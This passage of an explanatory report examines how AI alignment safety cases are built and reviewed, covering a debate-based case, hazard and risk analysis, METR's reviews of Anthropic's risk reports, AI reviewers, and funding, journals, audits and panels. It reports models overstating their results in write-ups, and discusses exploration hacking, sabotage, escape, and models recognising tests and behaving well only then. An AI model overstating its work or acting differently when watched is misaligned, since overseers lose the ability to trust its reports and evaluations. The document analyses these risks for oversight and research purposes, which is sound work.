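The first claim branches into three requirements. A good pair of debaters must be possible, training must have converged, and it must have converged on the good pair rather than on something worse. For the last requirement, Buhl and colleagues need to rule out "exploration hacking", the strategic avoidance described in the table, but they admit they don't yet know how. They also say it is mostly a hunch that exploration hacking is the main danger at this step, and they leave the space for evidence blank.

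They also leave a gap in the support for the second claim. Training can only approximate perfect play, so the case needs some assurance that small errors in the debaters' probabilities will not change the final answer. Where this does not hold, their preferred form of debate gives no answer, which is safe but not very useful.

The fourth claim depends on numbers that the sketch does not give. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions to write a paper and needs at least five bad ones to sabotage it. If errors occur at random in one action in 1,000, the chance of five or more is about 0.4%. If the error rate is five times higher, at one in 200, the chance is about 56%. The claim is therefore convincing at the lower rate but not at the higher one.

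Even the smaller figure depends on the errors being scattered at random. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that each error does as much harm as it can, but they still need each run to be isolated from the others. An agent that could interfere with the resetting of the data centre might sabotage many papers.

The sketch also covers only part of the company's system. The company would run a second copy of the model to advise its researchers, and that copy would need its own case because it might manipulate them. Buhl and colleagues say the agent in the data centre could do harm through false papers, malicious code or escape, but they work out the argument only for false papers. Their argument does not extend to uses where a single error could be disastrous.

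They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". The argument is still more useful than an unqualified endorsement of debate would be, because other researchers can see from its gaps what to work on.

### Why five good claims can make a weak case

Suppose researchers fill in the blanks, and a developer presents a case with five claims, all of which must be true. The evidence makes each claim 90% likely. If the claims are independent, the chance that all five are true is

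0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59, or 59%.

A system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is wrong, so a 41% chance that the argument is wrong does not mean a 41% chance of disaster. But a reviewer who found each claim convincing might not notice how weak the claims are in combination. For the whole case to be 90% likely, each of the five claims would have to be about 98% likely.

Claims about an AI system are rarely independent. If a model recognises when people are testing it, for example, several results could be invalid at once. The effect depends on whether the case needs all of its claims or can hold without some of them. The table compares a case that needs all five claims with one that needs only one of two arguments. Each claim or argument is still 90% likely to hold.

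| How the failures are related | All five claims hold | At least one of two arguments holds |
|---|---|---|
| They never happen together | 50% | 100% |
| They are independent | 59% | 99% |
| One shared cause accounts for half of each claim's risk | 72% | 95% |
| They always happen together | 90% | 90% |

When the five claims in the chain can fail from shared causes, all five are more likely to hold, because their failures overlap instead of adding up. The same overlap makes a backup argument less valuable. Buhl and colleagues suggest combining their debate argument with independent ones, based on the model's behaviour or internal workings, so that the whole case can survive a flaw in one of them. A developer who does this should explain why the same deception would not defeat both the debate argument and its backups.

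### Borrowing from safety engineers

Engineers in older industries have criticised how AI researchers use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) accepts that the work is new but argues that it departs from the practices it borrows. In safety-critical industries, engineers use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. Alignment researchers have tended to treat it as a justification that a developer writes after building the model. By then the developer has a strong interest in approving the design, which may be expensive to change.

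Some researchers have tried to apply hazard analysis itself to AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Simon Mylius, 2025) uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a method Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. The analyst draws a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what information comes back. For each control action, the analyst asks what would happen if it were missing, wrong or badly timed, or if it stopped too early or went on too long. Mylius applied this method to an existing safety case sketch and found possible causes of failure that a less structured analysis could miss.

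The retraining in the debate case shows how STPA works. A software fault might stop the retraining without anyone noticing. If the judge had made systematic mistakes, retraining would teach the agent to exploit them. Retraining might come only after a false paper had left the data centre, or a manager might pause it to save money. Most of these failures could happen even if the theory of debate were correct. Buhl and colleagues saw part of the problem and proposed regular outside checks that the company was following its own procedure. STPA would identify which parts of the procedure the inspectors should check.

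Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear power stations and spacecraft, estimates how likely a failure is, which STPA does not. It follows a chain of events and multiplies their probabilities. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues proposed a version for AI in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025). Assessors work systematically through a system's capabilities, knowledge and means of acting on the world, then estimate how likely each path to harm is and how severe the harm would be.

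In an invented example for the data centre, one paper in 100 contains sabotage, the company's checking process misses one false paper in 20, and researchers act on one in five of those without repeating the work. The chance of a harmful result is then

1/100 × 1/20 × 1/5 = 1/10,000 per paper.

A company producing 1,000 papers a year would have about a 10% chance of at least one such result. But in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the checker is a version of the model that wrote the paper. If a shared blind spot makes the checker miss every sabotaged paper, the risk rises to one in 500 per paper, and the company should expect two harmful results a year.

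Nuclear engineers can use the records of many pumps to estimate how often one fails. Nobody has comparable records of AI sabotage, so most of the probabilities would be expert guesses. Morse warned that wartime predictions could be wrong by a factor of ten before analysts had battle data, and his warning applies here too. The assessment is still useful for comparing designs. In this example, it suggests that the company should look for a checker with different weaknesses before paying for a slightly more accurate agent.

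### METR reviews Anthropic's case

Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has published complete arguments about its own systems. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Two other Anthropic employees and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without its redactions.

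Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains a longer argument about misalignment, with eight main claims. Some are about the models, for example that they are unlikely to have strong abilities they can hide, and very unlikely to have a severe misalignment that affects all their behaviour and that nobody has noticed. Others are about safeguards, for example that monitoring would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model misbehaved. One claim is that Anthropic has thought of the relevant threats, which any safety case has to assume in some form.

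The claim about unnoticed misalignment is supported by four others, based on earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of the current models, and tests of those models. Two of the four rate such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely", while the main claim rates it "very unlikely". Several moderate arguments can add up to a strong one if they would not all fail for the same reason. But Anthropic acknowledges that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the evidence from both the tests of the current models and the experience with earlier ones.

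In October 2026, three METR researchers assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

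They thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and not on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

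METR agrees that the risk is low, but its reasons matter more than its agreement. If the risk is low mainly because the models are not capable enough, the conclusion will stop holding as they improve, and Anthropic will then have to rely on the parts of its argument that METR found weakest.

METR had reached similar verdicts before. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model, but METR thought the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's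 evidence alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

A poor argument is worth correcting even when its conclusion is right, because the developer will probably use the same kind of argument for its next model, when the conclusion may be wrong. It is also easier to fix a survey before anyone needs it for a difficult decision.

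On 5 November, about two weeks after that review, METR published two more assessments, for which it had far more access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold in July. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

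The October reviewers could publish everything they wrote, but they saw less than the November assessors. Outsiders must take much of the November assessors' reasoning on trust, as they must with the confidential databases Aerospace uses to estimate the cost of space missions. METR did publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second group of evaluators might have read it differently.

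### Could AI systems do the judging?

Reviews like these take skilled people a long time, and AI systems already do much of the routine work in AI research. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) why evaluation may be harder to automate. If a model proposes a faster training method, people can run it and measure the speed. If it proposes an experiment, other scientists can repeat it. But some alignment research is conceptual, such as an argument that a training method will stay safe in models much more capable than today's. Nobody can test such an argument directly in advance, and experts can study it for years without agreeing.

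This makes it hard to train an AI evaluator and to tell whether the training worked. If people reward the reviews they find persuasive, the model may learn to be persuasive. Carlsmith hoped that AI systems could first speed up the empirical work, where mistakes are easier to find, and that the results would help people decide when to trust AI with conceptual questions.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan study the limits of AI's effects on society. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they expect AI to keep improving quickly but see "a growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. Evaluating a whole design involves both kinds of task. A computer can check a proof that debate matches the complete examination, or the probability of five bad actions, but it has no answer key to show whether the analyst has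 overlooked a threat or chosen the wrong criterion.

The evidence for the chasm includes an experiment that Kapoor and colleagues cite. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. They did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The original papers' authors graded the results and rejected both of the agents' papers.

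Two papers are a small sample, and researchers who have spent months on one answer may be hard to please with another. But there are other signs of trouble. METR (2026) found in June that, in an open-ended research task, Claude Mythos 5 sometimes chose poor measures of success and prioritised the wrong information. RAND's analysts also went wrong in choosing measures of success, and more powerful calculation does not correct that mistake.

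A measurable goal does not guarantee success either. David Owen of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) reported in October that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but did not fully solve the task. The first two models also overstated their results in their write-ups. This is a serious fault in an evaluator because its readers may have no other way to learn how good a design is.

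These studies mostly tested whether AI can do research, though, which is a different skill from judging it. A reader can spot a gap in a proof without being able to write a better proof. METR has begun to test conceptual reasoning more directly. Its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 included a benchmark called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (METR, 2026).

A closer test would give AI reviewers a new safety case while human experts were still reviewing it in private. The organisers could then count how many of the experts' serious objections the AI reviewers also found, and how many of the AI reviewers' other objections the experts accepted on reflection. Like the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, this would prevent the models from copying published answers. It would not reveal flaws that both the experts and the models missed, but the organisers could plant known errors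 to estimate how many both groups miss.

Anthropic has already tried an AI reviewer, in a section of its August report where Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment risk. Claude's approval is weak evidence, because a misaligned Claude might approve too, and a flaw in its training could affect both the behaviour under review and the review. Its objections are more useful. For example, if Claude says that someone counted a missing survey answer as a "no", a person can check the survey without trusting Claude.

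## Who pays for, publishes and rewards the judging of alignment proposals?

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which published the safety case based on debate, was to receive £66 million from the government in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, according to DSIT (2025), the British department responsible for science and technology. The department expects this to maintain AISI's current operations. But if prices rise by 2% a year, the last £60 million will be worth only £56.5 million in 2026/27 prices. The department also reserves the right to withdraw money from research that does not deliver the expected results.

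AISI's budget covers all of its work, including tests of what models can do, so only part of it pays for judging alignment proposals. The institute is well equipped to judge them. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* mentions more than 100 technical staff and priority access to the best models.

### Grants mostly pay for new methods

In July 2025 AISI and its partners started the Alignment Project, a fund for researchers outside the institute. Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reported that the fund offered up to £1 million per project, along with £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon. The fund later grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It received more than 800 applications and awarded 60 grants, so at most 7.5% succeeded.

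AISI first assessed each application for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's ability. A proposal to compare five existing alignment plans might do well on everything except innovation. AISI described three of the 60 successful projects to show the range of its choices. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules, incentives and memory could shape an AI system's behaviour. Researchers at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. All three projects develop new methods or theory, though they are a small sample.

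The grants averaged about £450,000, which is enough to pay for evaluation. If a specialist costs £120,000 a year, one grant could pay four people to study a single proposal for about eleven months.

The fund may not continue in its current form. In February 2026 the British government said in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that a second round was due to open. UK AISI now thinks a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, and other researchers from the team that ran the fund have founded a non-profit that is investing heavily in automating alignment research, according to *Sequent scale and automation*.

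Philanthropists pay for much of the work outside government and industry. The Alignment Project began with £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* called this a meaningful addition and compared it with about $12 million from Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area. Other donors, including a fund that supports a new alignment journal, pay for reviewing.

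AI developers fund evaluation mainly by employing evaluators. Anthropic's staff, for example, write the company's risk reports, which assess whole systems. Developers' outside grants are easier to trace. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also support it. A critic could object that AISI tests some of these companies' models while helping to distribute their money. AISI's staff have some protection because its core budget comes from the government, but a researcher who hopes for another grant might still hesitate to criticise a donor's alignment plan.

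### METR can refuse payment but still needs access

METR, which reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, relies on donations and does not charge AI companies for its evaluations. Companies have given it free use of models and computing credits. In 2024 it received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which brings together large philanthropic donors.

A company therefore can't punish METR for a bad review by refusing to pay, but it can refuse access next time. It can also limit what METR publishes, as Anthropic did in November. Aerospace had a stronger position in the space surveys. The National Academies hired it, and a mission's advocates risked their design's place in the ranking if they kept it out of the assessment. No AI customer or government has yet made a METR review a condition of using a model.

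Not charging for evaluations also limits how many METR can do. If donors pay for four large reviews a year and six companies release important models, METR has to choose among the companies, and one that offers good access is easier to choose than one that offers none. The public could then learn most about the developers that cooperate most.

### Illinois will require audits

Illinois has passed a law that gives outside auditors a right to see a developer's evidence. Northern Public Radio's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that the governor signed it on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying if that is later, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that the law covers models trained with more than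 10²⁶ operations and that a developer counts as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million. The law would not cover a very capable model trained with fewer operations.

California and New York have also passed laws on frontier AI, but neither requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Illinois also sets rules on auditors' conflicts of interest and on publishing audit results. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that developers there must give auditors everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. METR has had to negotiate for such access each time.

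However, the auditor will answer a narrower question than METR does. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the audit covers a developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls for complying. The law requires each large developer to write and follow a safety framework. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists what the framework must address, including catastrophic risk, cybersecurity and the company's own use of its models.

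Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test every new model for sabotage and to delay release if more than 1% of the tests find any. An auditor can check that the developer ran the tests, counted the failures correctly and would have delayed a model that failed. But if the model recognises the tests and behaves well only during them, the developer could pass the audit with a dangerous model. An auditor with the technical expertise that the law demands might notice this, but it is unclear whether a weak test would count as a breach.

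Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, objects that the law "describes a profession that does not exist". Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, expects AI auditors to work like financial accounting firms (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). The comparison is somewhat encouraging, because a legal requirement creates steady demand, which lets people make a living as specialists. But accountants have agreed rules for what a company's books should contain, while METR and Anthropic still disagree about what would count as good evidence that a model is aligned.

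Accounting also shows the risk of letting a company choose and pay its own auditor. An auditor who wants to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient, even with no other tie to the client. Illinois's rules on conflicts of interest and competence should exclude the worst choices. A state could go further by assigning auditors itself and billing the developers.

### Conferences and a forum

An evaluator who wants credit from other researchers needs somewhere to publish. In machine learning, leading conferences usually bring more prestige than journals. They give authors a quick decision and a publication that universities recognise. But they favour measurable improvements in performance, and their reviewers have many papers to read in a short time. Their workshops accept more varied work, but workshop papers help a researcher's career less.

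Conferences have begun to use AI to help with the reviewing load. For its 2026 meeting, AAAI gave each of 22,977 submissions one clearly labelled AI review, for less than $1 per paper. The AI reviews included no score or recommendation to accept or reject. In a survey with 5,834 responses, people rated them above human reviews on six of nine measures of quality, including how well they detected technical errors. Only 13.8% of reviewers reported that an AI review had changed their evaluation, and common faults in the AI reviews included poor judgement of a paper's novelty and significance. AI could therefore check the calculations in a whole-design evaluation at low cost, but human reviewers would still have to judge whether the evaluation had left out something important.

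Much alignment research has appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website that opened under that name in October 2018. According to a wiki entry by Pablo (2022), its founders thought they might have invested in a conference or journal two decades earlier, but believed an online forum could better coordinate researchers with very different approaches. The forum does not require contributions to contain a new method. Hubinger's comparison of eleven proposals and Soares's criticism of other people's plans both appeared there.

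Popular posts on the forum can attract detailed expert criticism within days, but nobody has a duty to review the others, and a hiring committee can't easily tell whether anyone competent has checked a post. The forum is therefore a good place to publish a comparison of alignment plans, but publishing one there is unlikely to help someone much in getting a university job.

### A journal that pays its reviewers

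The Alignment Journal, which its founders first planned to call *Alignment*, is an attempt to combine the forum's speed with a journal's standing. Its managing editors are Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay. The founders argued that good reviewing is scarce because reviewers get little for it, and proposed to pay them roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. One version of the scheme was

payment = ($100 + $20 × pages) × quality + bonuses.

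Quality is scored as 1 for a standard review and 2 for an excellent one. A reviewer earns a $100 bonus for each week the review is finished before a four-week deadline, and $300 for writing a public summary. A standard review of a 20-page paper, finished in three weeks, would earn $600. An excellent review of the same paper, finished in two weeks and with the summary, would earn $1,500.

The founders expected to spend about $3,000 on reviewers for each paper. They estimated that a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, so reviewing would add 1.5% to 6% to that cost. Paying reviewers by the page makes long papers expensive to review, which the founders thought could be appropriate, although they considered a cap. Without a cap, a standard review of a report as long as RAND's 324-page satellite study would cost $6,580 before bonuses.

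The founders called the public summary a "reviewer abstract". It would run to a few paragraphs and describe a paper's strengths, weaknesses and relation to earlier work, to help readers decide whether to read the paper. Reviewers could sign it and get public credit for their judgement. Ordinary journals usually discard reviewers' assessments and publish only the papers they accept.

The founders had already tried both ideas on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference. Reviewers were to receive $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for writing the abstract. With an average of 2.5 reviews per paper at about $300 each, the cost was

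2.5 × $300 + $100 = $850 per paper.

In one of the resulting abstracts, Daniel Herrmann explained what a paper on decision theory had contributed, then warned that its theorems relied on strong assumptions and that its framework suited one kind of theory better than rival theories. A reader would be unlikely to learn as much from the author's own abstract.

Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but were slower to answer authors after the conference. The organisers saw little conflict over the abstracts. When the organisers reported these results, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked for their views on the scheme, and they had no unpaid group for comparison, so the trial provides little evidence about whether payment improves reviews.

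Paying reviewers could also lead editors to favour their friends and reviewers to argue about whether their work was excellent. Many government employees, including AISI's, can't accept the money, but the founders offered to donate it to a charity of the reviewer's choice.

Under the founders' original plan, the journal would publish the summaries only for papers it accepted, and an author who disliked a summary could withdraw the paper. Readers would therefore never see the harshest verdicts. This may not matter much for a paper about a theorem, but a developer deciding whether to adopt an alignment plan would especially want to know if reviewers had found a fatal flaw.

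The fees would not support a full-time reviewer either. Someone who wrote 20 reviews a year at $1,000 each would earn $20,000. The founders wanted researchers to spend up to a quarter of their working time on reviewing and thought it would be bad for anyone to give up research entirely.

MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that the journal opened to all submissions in October 2026. It pays reviewers and now calls the public document a "review summary". Its website lists four papers under review, two of which still have no reviewers. According to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, its first year's money came from a pooled philanthropic fund, with smaller support from others.

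### Does the journal have room for synthesis?

The journal focuses on foundational research. A submission should make a claim that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark disappeared. One paper under review, for example, proves under what conditions a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI system's actions even though each reviewer may be misaligned.

In principle, the editors will accept "insightful translational and synthesis work" that is correct and valuable to at least some alignment researchers, even if it is not strictly novel. They will reject surveys "without deep synthesis" and research-agenda essays that lack a strong technical or conceptual contribution.

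These rules suit some whole-design evaluations better than others. The safety case based on debate could qualify, because it describes a hypothetical company and its gaps would matter for many systems. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report would be less likely to qualify, since much of its value is in what it shows about particular models and one company's monitoring. The journal is also unlikely for now to review work on human-AI interaction, governance or security engineering, yet an evaluator of the debate proposal has to consider the company's staff, managers and data centre as well as the theory.

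The editors are starting with a narrow scope because they can review a field well only if they have a good editor for it. They also worried that a new journal might lose standing with mathematicians if it published softer work too early. They expect the scope to change as the board grows.

*Superalignment Anti-Literature Review*, which is already under review, is the first test of whether the journal will publish criticism of other people's methods. It examines 23 ways of controlling a superintelligent AI, including debate, interpretability and a shutdown button, and concentrates on their limitations. The journal had found two of the paper's three reviewers, more than for any of the other papers. If the journal publishes it, authors will know that such criticism can count as a contribution. Publication would be a weaker precedent for evaluating how several methods work together in one system.

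### Panels and a possible federal centre

Governments have also created bodies that review evidence about AI, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews evidence about climate change. In 2023 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI division, called for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. Others have looked to the federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) that advise the US government as a model. These arrangements would give evaluators quite different powers.

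| Body | Sponsor | Mandate | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | A group of governments, with staff supplied by Britain | Summarise evidence about the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI | Mainly published research |
| UN scientific panel on AI | The UN General Assembly | Report every year on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI | No power to demand companies' data |
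| An FFRDC for AI (proposed) | A US government agency | Evaluate systems for the agency over many years | Whatever the agency can obtain and share |

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a summit in Britain in November 2023. Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Like the IPCC, it does not recommend policies.

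One objection is that AI changes too quickly for large reports. The team has responded by publishing shorter updates between editions, which reduces the delay. But authors who work from published research still can't see most of what developers know about their own models.

People who write assessments of alignment proposals may also have plans of their own to promote. Bengio's LawZero, for example, received an Alignment Project grant to develop its design, and leading climate modellers helped write the IPCC reports that used their scenarios. It would be better to let such people explain their plans and have others write the sections that judge those plans than to exclude everyone with a plan, which would rule out many of the people who understand the subject.

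The UN General Assembly created its panel in August 2025 and appointed the 40 members the following February, over American opposition. They serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The wide membership should make it easier for countries without large AI companies to trust the panel's reports. But American companies develop many of the leading models, and the panel will find it hard to get evidence from them without the US government's help.

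Neither body is responsible for comparing complete alignment proposals. Both could still encourage such comparisons, as the IPCC did when its deadlines and requests for scenarios gave climate modellers a reason to run the same cases. An AI panel could ask several teams to assess the same hypothetical system, such as the data centre in the debate proposal, and publish where their conclusions differed. Because the system is hypothetical, no company would have to reveal its secrets.

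An FFRDC could study real systems in more depth if its sponsor could get it access. The Air Force could show Aerospace's engineers the missile companies' designs because it was buying the missiles. AI developers sell mostly to private customers, so a US agency would have few designs to pass on unless companies cooperated or Congress required them to. The Illinois law shows that a legislature can give an outside auditor the right to see unredacted evidence. Congress could give a federal centre a similar right, subject to the usual FFRDC rules.

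The centre would also have to hire people whom AI companies want. AISI has recruited senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so public bodies can attract them. Keeping them is harder. AISI's chief scientist, for example, left to start a non-profit.
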